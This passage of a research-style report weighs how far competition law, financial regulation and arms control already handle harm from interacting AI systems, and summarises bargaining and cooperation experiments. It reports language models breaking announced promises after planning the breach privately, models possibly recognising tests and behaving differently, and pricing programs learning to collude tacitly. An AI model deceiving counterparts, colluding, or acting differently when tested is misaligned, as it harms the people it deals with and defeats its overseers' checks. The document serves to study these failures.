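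Clifton's last reply is that the research could inform strategy today. If there are fundamental limits to how well AI systems can cooperate, people should know this before they choose between a world with many powerful AI systems and a world with one. Shah's qualification about strategy research allows for this, although a few good studies would probably be enough.

### The dispute among people who fear extinction

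Some people who worry mainly about extinction don't want to put single-system alignment first. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify research by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. Most safety research concerns one person, or one unified institution, that delegates a task to one system. Critch and Krueger don't expect this situation to last. Once someone builds a powerful system that does what its owner wants, outsiders will demand a share of control, and the owners may disagree about how to use it. The makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it. As a result, many people will soon be giving instructions to many systems.

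Critch and Krueger leave open how well people would cope. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for hope, since countries agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and did so only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Their reasons for pessimism are the flash crash of 2010 and the First World War, in which military tactics had not caught up with machine guns and poison gas. They conclude that researchers should study the technical problems that arise when many people use many AI systems before the world urgently needs solutions.

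Their report examines 29 research directions without ranking them. Critch published his own ranking in November 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. It scored ten fields by how much new contributions would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad, and by how neglected the fields were. Critch called the scores entirely subjective.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness (out of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (out of 10) |
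|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | How to hold AI systems and their makers responsible | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | How AI systems reach their decisions | 8 | 6 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can combine many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 |
| Fairness | How to keep automated decisions fair | 6 | 3 |
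| Side-effect minimisation | How to avoid unintended harm while completing a task | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents, including decision theory and game theory | 3 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 4 |
| Preference learning | How AI systems can learn what people want | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness to new conditions | How to keep AI systems working when circumstances change | 1 | 3 |

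Critch thinks most of the existential risk from AI comes from the complexity of many interacting systems, yet he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a score of only 2. He expected companies to use the research mostly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He saw the most promise in projects that get separately trained agents to cooperate, because these might prevent destructive clashes, but he warned that the same work could help machines cooperate in ways that leave humans out.

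Critch gave low scores to preference learning and robustness because companies already need both to sell their products. He also criticized alignment research in general, arguing that progress on it would speed up the release of powerful systems and leave governments less time to agree on treaties. Interpretability scored well partly because institutions that rely on AI may become opaque to each other, and seeing how each other's systems work would help them cooperate.

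Critch's ranking offers less support for Clifton's agenda than his view of the danger might suggest. The agenda's work on decision theory, open code and learning agents falls largely within the fields Critch scored 3 and 2. He favours fields that would help society govern AI. But he shares Clifton's objection to leaving everything to future systems, and calls leaving questions about social choice to them "a terrible idea". He argues that people who have not studied these questions themselves will be less able to check whether the answers make sense.

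### Christiano's reply

In discussions of this ranking and a later post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Critch had overlooked the most direct benefit of alignment. If developers can better control what their AI systems are trying to do, the systems are less likely to do something disastrous that nobody wants.

They also disagreed about what happens when alignment research succeeds. Critch thinks companies release a product roughly when it becomes reliable enough, so better research mostly brings the release date forward. Christiano thinks companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 150, for example 70 for reliability and 80 for speed. If research raises reliability to 80, the company can release the system with a speed of only 70, and the public gets a more reliable product.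 If the reliability threshold were fixed, as Critch assumes, the public would get the same reliability a little sooner.

In March 2021 Critch described how a catastrophe might happen without any single rogue system. Companies hand their management to AI, and the automated companies trade with one another and grow. Each board of directors wants its AI manager to check in less often, because rivals whose managers check in less move faster. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to agree to do it. The companies gradually devote themselves to production for its own sake and use up resources that people need to live.

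Critch saw this mainly as a failure of bargaining. Christiano called it a central example of misalignment, because a system that keeps its board happy while knowingly helping to cause the board members' deaths is not doing what they want. An aligned system would warn them and protect their interests. Christiano agreed that aligned systems would not automatically be good at bargaining, but he thought better alignment would make the whole story much less likely.

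They also differed over how much competition disadvantages companies or countries that protect human values. Christiano argued that protecting people costs so little that the disadvantage would build up very slowly. Suppose most of the world reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If growth is proportional to investment, then by the time the world economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group will still have about 69% of its original share. Christiano himself estimated about half. Critch replied that ruthless methods could also spread by imitation. A country that wanted to protect human values might copy its rival's methods to keep up, until the people and machines pursuing only growth had taken over in both.

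Shulman sided mostly with Christiano. He expected reasonably good alignment to remove a large majority of the risk, because honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die. Only a few governments would need to reach a deal, and they would have an overwhelming reason to. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

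Christiano did not think alignment would solve everything, and he considered improving the institutions that will have to deal with AI one of the most important things in the world. But he expected most of that work to look unlike AI research, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also wanted AI systems to become better at the tasks that help guide society. He did not place multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice near the top of his priorities. This part of his reply is the most awkward for Clifton, because someone could agree that conflict is the main danger and still hire diplomats and lawyers instead of game theorists.

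The two camps disagree less than the argument suggests. Shah thought removing either the alignment failure or the coordination failure would make Critch's story implausible. His best guess was that additional technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, but he thought each researcher's interest in a problem mattered more. Critch agreed emphatically and said he mainly wanted people who worried about extinction to have more than one thing to work on.

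### Evidence that would change minds

Critch has said he would send new researchers to alignment instead of cooperation if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their AI systems do what the companies wanted. Christiano thinks this is the wrong test, because companies may try hard and still fail, or settle for systems that look good in audits but are not safe. A better test would be whether commercial pressure leads companies to fix the serious alignment problems that researchers find, or only the ones that customers notice. If companies kept releasing systems with dangerous flaws despite their efforts, Critch would have much less reason to expect industry to solve alignment.

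Christiano told Critch that an argument about the relative size of the risks would be most likely to change his view. An experiment based on the flash war could help inform that argument. Researchers could give rival teams AI advisers that had passed strict alignment tests, set the teams a series of disputes, and ask each adviser beforehand how likely each dispute was to escalate. If the advisers predicted escalation in 5% of cases and it happened in 40%, Shulman's expectation of reliable warnings would look too optimistic. If their forecasts were accurate and the teams acted on them, the case for separate research on conflict would be much weaker. Experiments on whether stronger models cooperate better are also relevant to the super-cooperative hypothesis, but a model can cooperate well in a test and still fail to predict a war.

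Critch has continued to argue that people underrate disasters involving many systems. In *my theory of change for working in ai healthtech* (2024), he describes an extinction that happens gradually, involves many parties, and has the consent of at least a small fraction of humanity. His main proposed remedy is a worldwide agreement to permanently prioritize industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming and education. That would take enormous cooperation, but economists and politicians would have to do most of the work, and little of it would involve teaching AI systems to bargain.

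## Are these harms neglected, given competition law, financial regulation and arms control?

Economists, lawyers and politicians already deal with several of the harms described so far. Competition authorities pursue firms that fix prices, exchanges halt trading in falling markets, and diplomats negotiate limits on weapons. This matters because extra money usually achieves more on neglected problems, which receive little work relative to their size, since the easiest discoveries remain to be made. If existing institutions had these harms under control, someone who does not put suffering first would have little reason to fund more research on them.

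### Price-fixing without an agreement

The main American law against price-fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. To win a case, customers or the government must show that firms agreed to limit competition, though circumstantial evidence can be enough. Watching a rival's price and matching it is legal, and the Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". The rule has a practical basis, because the owner of a petrol station can see the sign across the road and a judge could hardly order the owner to ignore it when setting prices.

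When people agree to fix prices, using software to do it makes little legal difference. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the plan. The case from the laboratory experiments is harder, because the programs learn separately not to undercut each other, and nobody meets, sends a message or makes a promise. Each firm is responsible for the prices its software charges, but a high price is not illegal by itself, so customers could pay as much as they would to a cartel and have nobody to sue.

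The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, also enforces a broader ban on "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. It tried to use this power against parallel pricing by the makers of a petrol additive, but an appeals court threw out its order in 1984 because the Commission had shown neither an anticompetitive purpose nor the lack of a legitimate business reason for what they did. A shopkeeper who installed a pricing program to save time would probably pass that test easily.

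### The RealPage settlements

The largest American test of pricing software so far has been in rented housing. RealPage, a Texas company, collected private lease data from landlords and recommended rents to them. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude. A federal court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million, as Strupp reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the settling companies deny wrongdoing and the court has not decided who was right.

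The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software had cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone. The renters' settlements cover about seven years and come to less than a tenth of that. Governments have won further payments, such as the $9.3 million that two landlords agreed to pay the District of Columbia (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). If the estimate is anywhere near right, the penalties would still do little to deter a company that expected similar gains.

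The changes in conduct may matter more than the money. In November 2025 RealPage agreed with the US Justice Department to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and to train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. These terms address a shared supplier that knows what every landlord is doing. They would not affect the language models in Fish and colleagues' experiment, which kept prices high without any information more confidential than their rivals' past prices.

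In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competitors do not break Section 1 merely by each buying the same pricing software. Guests at Las Vegas hotels had sued several hotel companies and Cendyn, which supplied the companies with software that recommended room rates. The hotels did not have to accept the recommendations, and the guests did not claim on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. The guests had also dropped their claim that the hotels had conspired with one another, so the court did not rule on it. The ruling is compatible with RealPage's settlements, and together they place almost no limits on separately run programs that read public prices.

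### New state laws and stronger powers in Europe

Some American states have begun to restrict pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into accepting its recommendations. The term covers any method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law also makes it easier to begin a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the companies acted independently. New York has banned landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends what to charge.

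Both laws target shared software. Two shops that gave the same language model separate instructions might fall within California's definition, but without coercion, someone would still have to prove an agreement. Two shops using models from different companies would fall outside it, even though Lee found that mixing models did not reduce collusion on average.

European Union law reaches somewhat further than American law because it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. In 2016 the EU's highest court considered a Lithuanian booking platform that had told travel agents it was capping their discounts. The court held that judges could presume an agent had joined in if it knew of the message and did not object. But the law still requires some contact between firms, even if only through a platform, and firms may adapt to what they see their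 rivals do. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing software just as it is for an employee. This prevents a firm from blaming its software for an agreement, but does not extend liability to cases where there was no agreement.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes if some feature of it harms competition, without finding that anyone broke the law. After one such investigation, the owner of Heathrow had to sell Gatwick and Stansted airports. The authority could use the same power to forbid sellers from reacting to each other's prices within minutes. Germany gave its competition authority a similar power in 2023, but the European Commission considered one in 2020 and dropped it. British and German officials could therefore act against programs that had learned on their own to collude, if they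 could show that this was happening and knew which change would stop it.

### Safeguards in financial markets

Financial regulators do not need to prove an agreement. Most of the safeguards take effect when a price or an order crosses a limit, whatever the reason.

| Safeguard | How it works | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%; at 20% it stops until the next day | Halted trading four times in March 2020 |
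| Price band | A large company's share cannot trade more than about 5% from its average over the past five minutes; if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes | Caused nearly 1,300 pauses on 24 August 2015 |
| Kill switch | European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once | Limits the damage from a faulty program, but also removes that firm's offers to buy |
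| Testing before launch | European firms must check that a program behaves as intended and keeps working in a stressed market | Makes faults in a single program easier to find |

The price bands address the worst trades of the 2010 crash. If a share has averaged $100, nobody can now sell it for less than about $95 until the average moves. The price can still fall a long way, but only in steps, with pauses that give buyers time to return.

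Financial regulators can also identify somebody to punish. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for lacking proper controls on its orders. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and the trader cancelled the rest after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold, which briefly pushed down European markets. British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million. Responsibility was much clearer in these cases than a court would find it between two pricing programs.

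A badly designed safeguard can cause the selling it is supposed to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market at 7%. On 7 January shares reached the first limit within minutes of opening. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit stopped them, and the market closed for the day about two minutes later. China suspended the system after four days. AI agents that knew the rules could react the same way, but faster. Pauses can also cause confusion, as on 24 August 2015, when they made it harder for traders to bring the prices of some funds back into line with the shares those funds owned.

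The larger gap is in testing. European firms must test their trading systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. This shows whether a system can cope with a busy day, but not how other firms' programs would respond to its orders. Kill switches have a similar weakness, since each firm decides when it is prudent to stop. In 2010, several firms' systems paused automatically as prices swung. This was sensible for each firm but left the market with fewer buyers. The rules also do little about damage that builds up quietly, such as when trading programs learn to hold back together, because no price crosses a limit.

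Safeguards also vary between markets. Over roughly a day in October 2025, cryptocurrency exchanges automatically closed about $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money. Falling prices forced sales that pushed prices down further, and no circuit breaker covered all the exchanges.

Financial authorities know that AI agents could make these problems worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned, like Hall, that models might learn to profit from market stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from many countries, found in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs criticised the Bank, the Treasury and the financial conduct regulator for waiting to see what happened, and asked for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank's simulations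 of herding are a reasonable response, but they show that regulators do not yet know which features of AI agents to regulate.

### Arms control is losing treaties

No authority can fine a nuclear power, so arms control depends on governments accepting limits and letting others check that they comply, which they now do less often. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. In May the five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even though the chair had cut the draft to basic principles. It was the third review in a row to fail, though the treaty remains in force.

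Although neither treaty had rules on AI, these failures matter for AI conflict because inspections reduced the private information that can lead rivals to fight.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, and Russia blocked formal negotiations. The members agreed to keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises an account in the Guardian,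 adds that any instrument they produce may not be legally binding.

A treaty would have covered only part of the danger. A language model that advises a general does not select and attack targets, so it would probably fall outside the rules, however harsh its advice. An officer who approves one of a machine's targets every minute or two might meet a requirement for human control but have no time to exercise it.

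The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, declined to join even a voluntary declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

### American and Chinese promises of human control

The United States and China have been more willing to make statements to each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts of that meeting. China said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the United States described exchanging views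 on risks and benefits. Lonergan notes that the measures have no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary steps the United States and the Soviet Union took to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War.

The most specific promise came in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also described the promise as covering any military decision made by AI, which is much broader, and he did not say what counts as major. The difference matters because each step in a flash war may be minor, so two countries could keep the narrower promise and still end up in a major battle that no person chose.

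A day before Bessent spoke, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

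Armed forces are using AI for more of the work that comes before a nuclear decision. In the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying that AI is "now integral" to the command's analysis of large amounts of data. Kimball warns that the resulting speed may weaken human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them. Even a president with sole control of the launch order could base it on a machine's mistaken warning.

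### The Brookings proposals

More detailed ideas have come from unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed an explicit ban on letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted both countries to adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different levels of automation.

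Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's automated cyber defences provoked the other's, the first country could call to explain that its action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Experience with the existing hotline is discouraging. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that Chinese officials will not speak until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements about the new incident channel did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The other side might not believe even a prompt call. A hotline would help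 more in a crisis that develops over days, or if the caller could send evidence the other side could check.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China has an obvious office to receive them, since its Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons. In Washington, responsibility is split among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Perry World House sees one advantage in the private sector's large role in AI. Companies' standards and tests are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret military programs.

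### Money and staff for research

This official activity is work on the harms, but little of it is research into how AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the best-known funder devoted to that subject, began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment. In 2025, by comparison, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals. One of the call's 21 research areas covered hidden messages between models, but none was about conflict between agents with different owners. AI companies also pay for much of the work on single systems and rarely publish what they spend, so the real funding gap is probably wider.

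The number of researchers supports the same conclusion. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk together probably employed fewer than 50 people. That comparison leaves out university researchers who study game theory or train groups of learning agents, and economists who study pricing algorithms. Much of what is known about algorithmic collusion comes from economists who took up the subject without prompting from AI safety charities.

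The foundation's first donor was a Swiss non-profit then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures. Its stated aim was to improve the quality of life of future generations, which does not imply suffering-focused ethics. But it has been one of the main funders of work on s-risks, so concern about vast suffering very probably influenced the gift. People who put suffering first therefore helped pay for some of the research that now appeals to people with other priorities. This history does not weaken the research, since an experiment on shared fisheries gives the same result whoever pays for it. But it suggests that other funders would have started later on their own.

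Governments now fund work on interactions between AI agents, so the claim that hardly anyone works on them is much less true than it was in 2021. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has a £50 million programme called Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate and coordinate securely on people's behalf. Its budget is roughly four times the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding commitment, and the work overlaps with Clifton's interest in promises that machines can verify. Australia's industry department funded the guide by Reid and colleagues, which covers who can act on each risk and identifies risks that nobody is responsible for.

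How neglected AI conflict seems depends heavily on whose work one counts, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the world spends $5 million a year on AI conflict research and $100 million on single-system safety, and that a 20% increase in spending would solve the same share of the problem in either field. An extra $1 million for conflict research would then solve as large a share of its problem as an extra $20 million for single-system safety. Conflict research would be the better investment as long as AI conflict was more than a twentieth as important as single-system safety. But if regulators and economists already do another $95 million of relevant work each year, spending on the two problems is equal and conflict research loses this advantage.

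Low spending can also reflect a considered judgement. Shah and Christiano both thought about technical research on interacting agents and preferred other work. A funder who trusts their judgement should treat the small budget partly as evidence that the research is hard to do well, not just as an opportunity.

### What the regulators cannot yet do

Collusion between pricing programs is not neglected as a whole, since courts, legislatures and economists are all working on it, but research on how to detect it is. A competition authority with plenty of lawyers may still be unable to tell whether two programs have learned to collude. It would need a test like Calvano and colleagues', which forces one program to cut its price and checks whether the other punishes it. An authority could try this on copies of the firms' software, but the result might change whenever a firm updated its model or edited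 a sentence of the model's instructions. Research on reliable tests would be most useful in Britain and Germany, where officials could act on the results. In the United States, proof that one program punishes another for undercutting would not prove that their owners had agreed to anything, so changing the law may matter more than improving the test.

Financial regulators have the strongest powers and the clearest technical question: how many similar agents can a market absorb? No broker can answer this alone, but an exchange could ask brokers for copies of their trading agents and run them together through a simulated fall in prices. This might reveal a chain of sales that separate tests would miss. Central banks have the money and data to do this work themselves. An outside funder could still help by developing the methods, as Wang and Saxena did in a small way, but would struggle to argue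 that nobody else would pay.

The shortage is most serious in arms control, where software can be changed soon after an inspector approves it. Governments that promised to keep humans in control would need tools to prove that a person had approved an attack. This raises the same problem of credible disclosure as proving that a missile had misfired. Such tools cannot make governments willing to use them, and after Geneva it would be easy to conclude that the tools can wait.

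The history of nuclear testing suggests that arms control can depend on research begun long before a treaty is signed. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground explosions, partly because they could not agree on how to verify a ban. The American government was already funding seismologists to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. That research took decades to mature, and it helped make possible the monitoring network for the 1996 treaty, which also bans underground tests. The treaty has never entered into force, but governments now have a way to detect underground tests.

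## Do lessons from today's failures apply to bargaining between advanced AI systems?

Researchers who study today's AI agents cannot be sure that their findings will apply to more advanced systems. Seismologists who worked on detecting nuclear tests had that assurance when they studied small explosions, because large ones produce the same kinds of waves. A lesson from pricing programs or simulated generals applies to bargaining between advanced AI systems only if the same cause is at work in both cases, the agents are similar enough to react to it in the same way, and the remedy still works on agents capable enough to look for a way around it.

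### Applying the tests

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists five causes of conflict: private information, promises that nobody can trust, misread actions, incompatible commitments, and a lack of interest in agreement. Today's best-documented failures involve only some of these causes.

| Failure | Causes of conflict it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing programs that keep prices high | Sellers cannot trust each other not to undercut, and may miss or misread a price cut | Explicit threats, incompatible commitments |
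| Flash crashes | None clearly; the programs react to prices and do not bargain | Threats, promises, any deal to reject |
| Simulated military crises | Private information about accidents, misread actions, and rules that reward winning over agreement | Commitments that an agent cannot take back |

Only the crisis simulations contain deliberate threats, and even there the models could back down. Many threats are harmless because the party making them can back down, so the simulations leave out what most worries Clifton, which is threats from systems that can't.

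It is also doubtful that today's agents resemble advanced AI systems. Many of the pricing experiments used agents based on tables of numbers, and the trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Advanced AI systems are more likely to develop from language models, but these differ greatly from people and from each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with published results for humans. Across studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. Each model either cooperated far more often than that or never cooperated. A lesson from one model may therefore not apply even to other current models.

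Some of the remedies look likely to keep working on more advanced systems. A fine that takes away the profit from collusion does not depend on the seller making a mistake, so it should also deter a more intelligent seller if the authority can still detect the collusion. A trading halt works on any agent, but agents that see it coming may rush to sell first, as Chinese investors did in 2016. Testing a military adviser before using it helps only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Cobben and colleagues searched ten models' written reasoning for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour, and found them in only 0.34% of samples. But a more capable model might recognise a test without writing this down.

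### Two fair deals and no agreement

The experiment in which separately trained programs failed to agree on a concert is much closer to what Clifton fears. It appears in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which studies games where several agreements would benefit all the players, but they disagree about which to choose. In one version, the two composers correspond to different kinds of fairness. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

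| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives equal shares, which is better for the player who would get less under Bach. Suppose one company trains the first player to maximize the total and another trains the second to share equally. The first goes to hear Bach, the second goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing.

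Players who aren't selfish can fail in the same way. If the first player insisted on equality and the second on the highest total, each would hold out for the deal that favoured the other, and both would still get nothing. They could toss a coin that both can see to choose between the deals, for an average of 3 and 1.5. That is the best result under another standard of fairness, which maximises the product of the two players' gains, but the players would have to agree on that standard first.

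The problem persists when the game is repeated. Suppose each player follows a strategy that is stable with a like-minded partner. When the two meet, the first player cannot average more than 2. If it could do better by insisting on Bach against a partner that wanted Stravinsky, it would have broken an agreement to hear Stravinsky, so that agreement would never have been stable. By the same reasoning, the second player cannot average more than 1.

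Stastny and colleagues trained programs with LOLA and with a form of tit for tat, which cooperates until it detects cheating and then punishes it. These methods work well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with several deals that could seem fair, programs did best with partners from their own training run. They did somewhat worse with separately trained partners that shared their idea of fairness, and much worse with separately trained partners that did not.

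The most detailed results come from a game in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Some coins can be collected only together and benefit one player more, while others can be collected only alone. Pairs of tit-for-tat programs played the game, each following one of two ideas of fairness: maximizing the total reward or avoiding inequality. Scores ranged from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for the best outcome under either idea. Pairs scored 0.82 when both programs maximized the total and 0.95 when both avoided inequality. When the first maximized the total and the second avoided inequality, they scored 0.12. With these roles swapped, they scored 0.92, probably because each program then sought less than the other would give. Some of the lost cooperation occurred because a program could treat its partner's attempt to even out the rewards as cheating and punish it.

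Stastny and colleagues' remedy was a program that accepts either idea of fairness. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the program picks again at random before any punishment. Making the second player flexible raised the score of the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible program that meets an inflexible one follows the inflexible program's rule. An owner who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to use an inflexible program, and if both owners do this, the remedy no longer works.

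The experiment passes the test of cause because it contains a simple form of incompatible commitments. Its agents are a weaker match for advanced AI systems, because they were small neural networks that knew exactly what their partners wanted. The remedy might work on more capable agents, but their owners would still be tempted to make them stubborn.

### Language models that negotiate

Language models can already fail to agree when an agreement is available. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) ran 1,080 negotiations between driving agents, of which 69.4% ended in agreement. Pairs whose goals included fairness generally agreed more often than aggressive pairs. Some negotiations recovered from a confrontation when one agent lowered its bid while continuing to argue. In others, the confrontation continued and the agents' demands moved further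 apart.

Other experiments found agents that were too accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) put people, language models and programs based on probability theory in the same trading game. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while the probability-based programs pushed hard for gains and often rejected offers. People made concessions out of fairness. Agents could behave this differently and still earn similar overall gains, so a company that compared only the final results might miss how its negotiator would behave against a tougher opponent.

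In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it accurately and early, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often responded to the other side's wishes without asking for anything valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. When agents had to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

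Better reasoning could plausibly stop an agent from accepting poor offers. But the agent might then also reject more deals, as the probability-based programs did, so fewer negotiating mistakes could lead to more breakdowns.

### Promises, contracts and threats

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their word. In each of ten rounds, five agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. The experiment covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, with 20 trials for each of 126 combinations of game and group.

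No model was consistently honest. When all the agents in a group used the same model, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 96.7% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% of the time in a game where everyone's reward depended on the smallest effort any player made. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the games, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan.

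Broken promises were not always harmful. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but then ordered cheap ones, and all of them ended up better off than the GPT agents, who ordered expensive meals. Mixing models was the clearer danger, because some treated announcements as binding and others did not. This created gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

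Agents could break those announcements without penalty. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested arrangements that agents could rely on. They told six models to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

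| Arrangement | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past actions | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract that moves points between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract works by changing what selfish agents want to do. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the players sign a contract that makes a lone defector pay its partner 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

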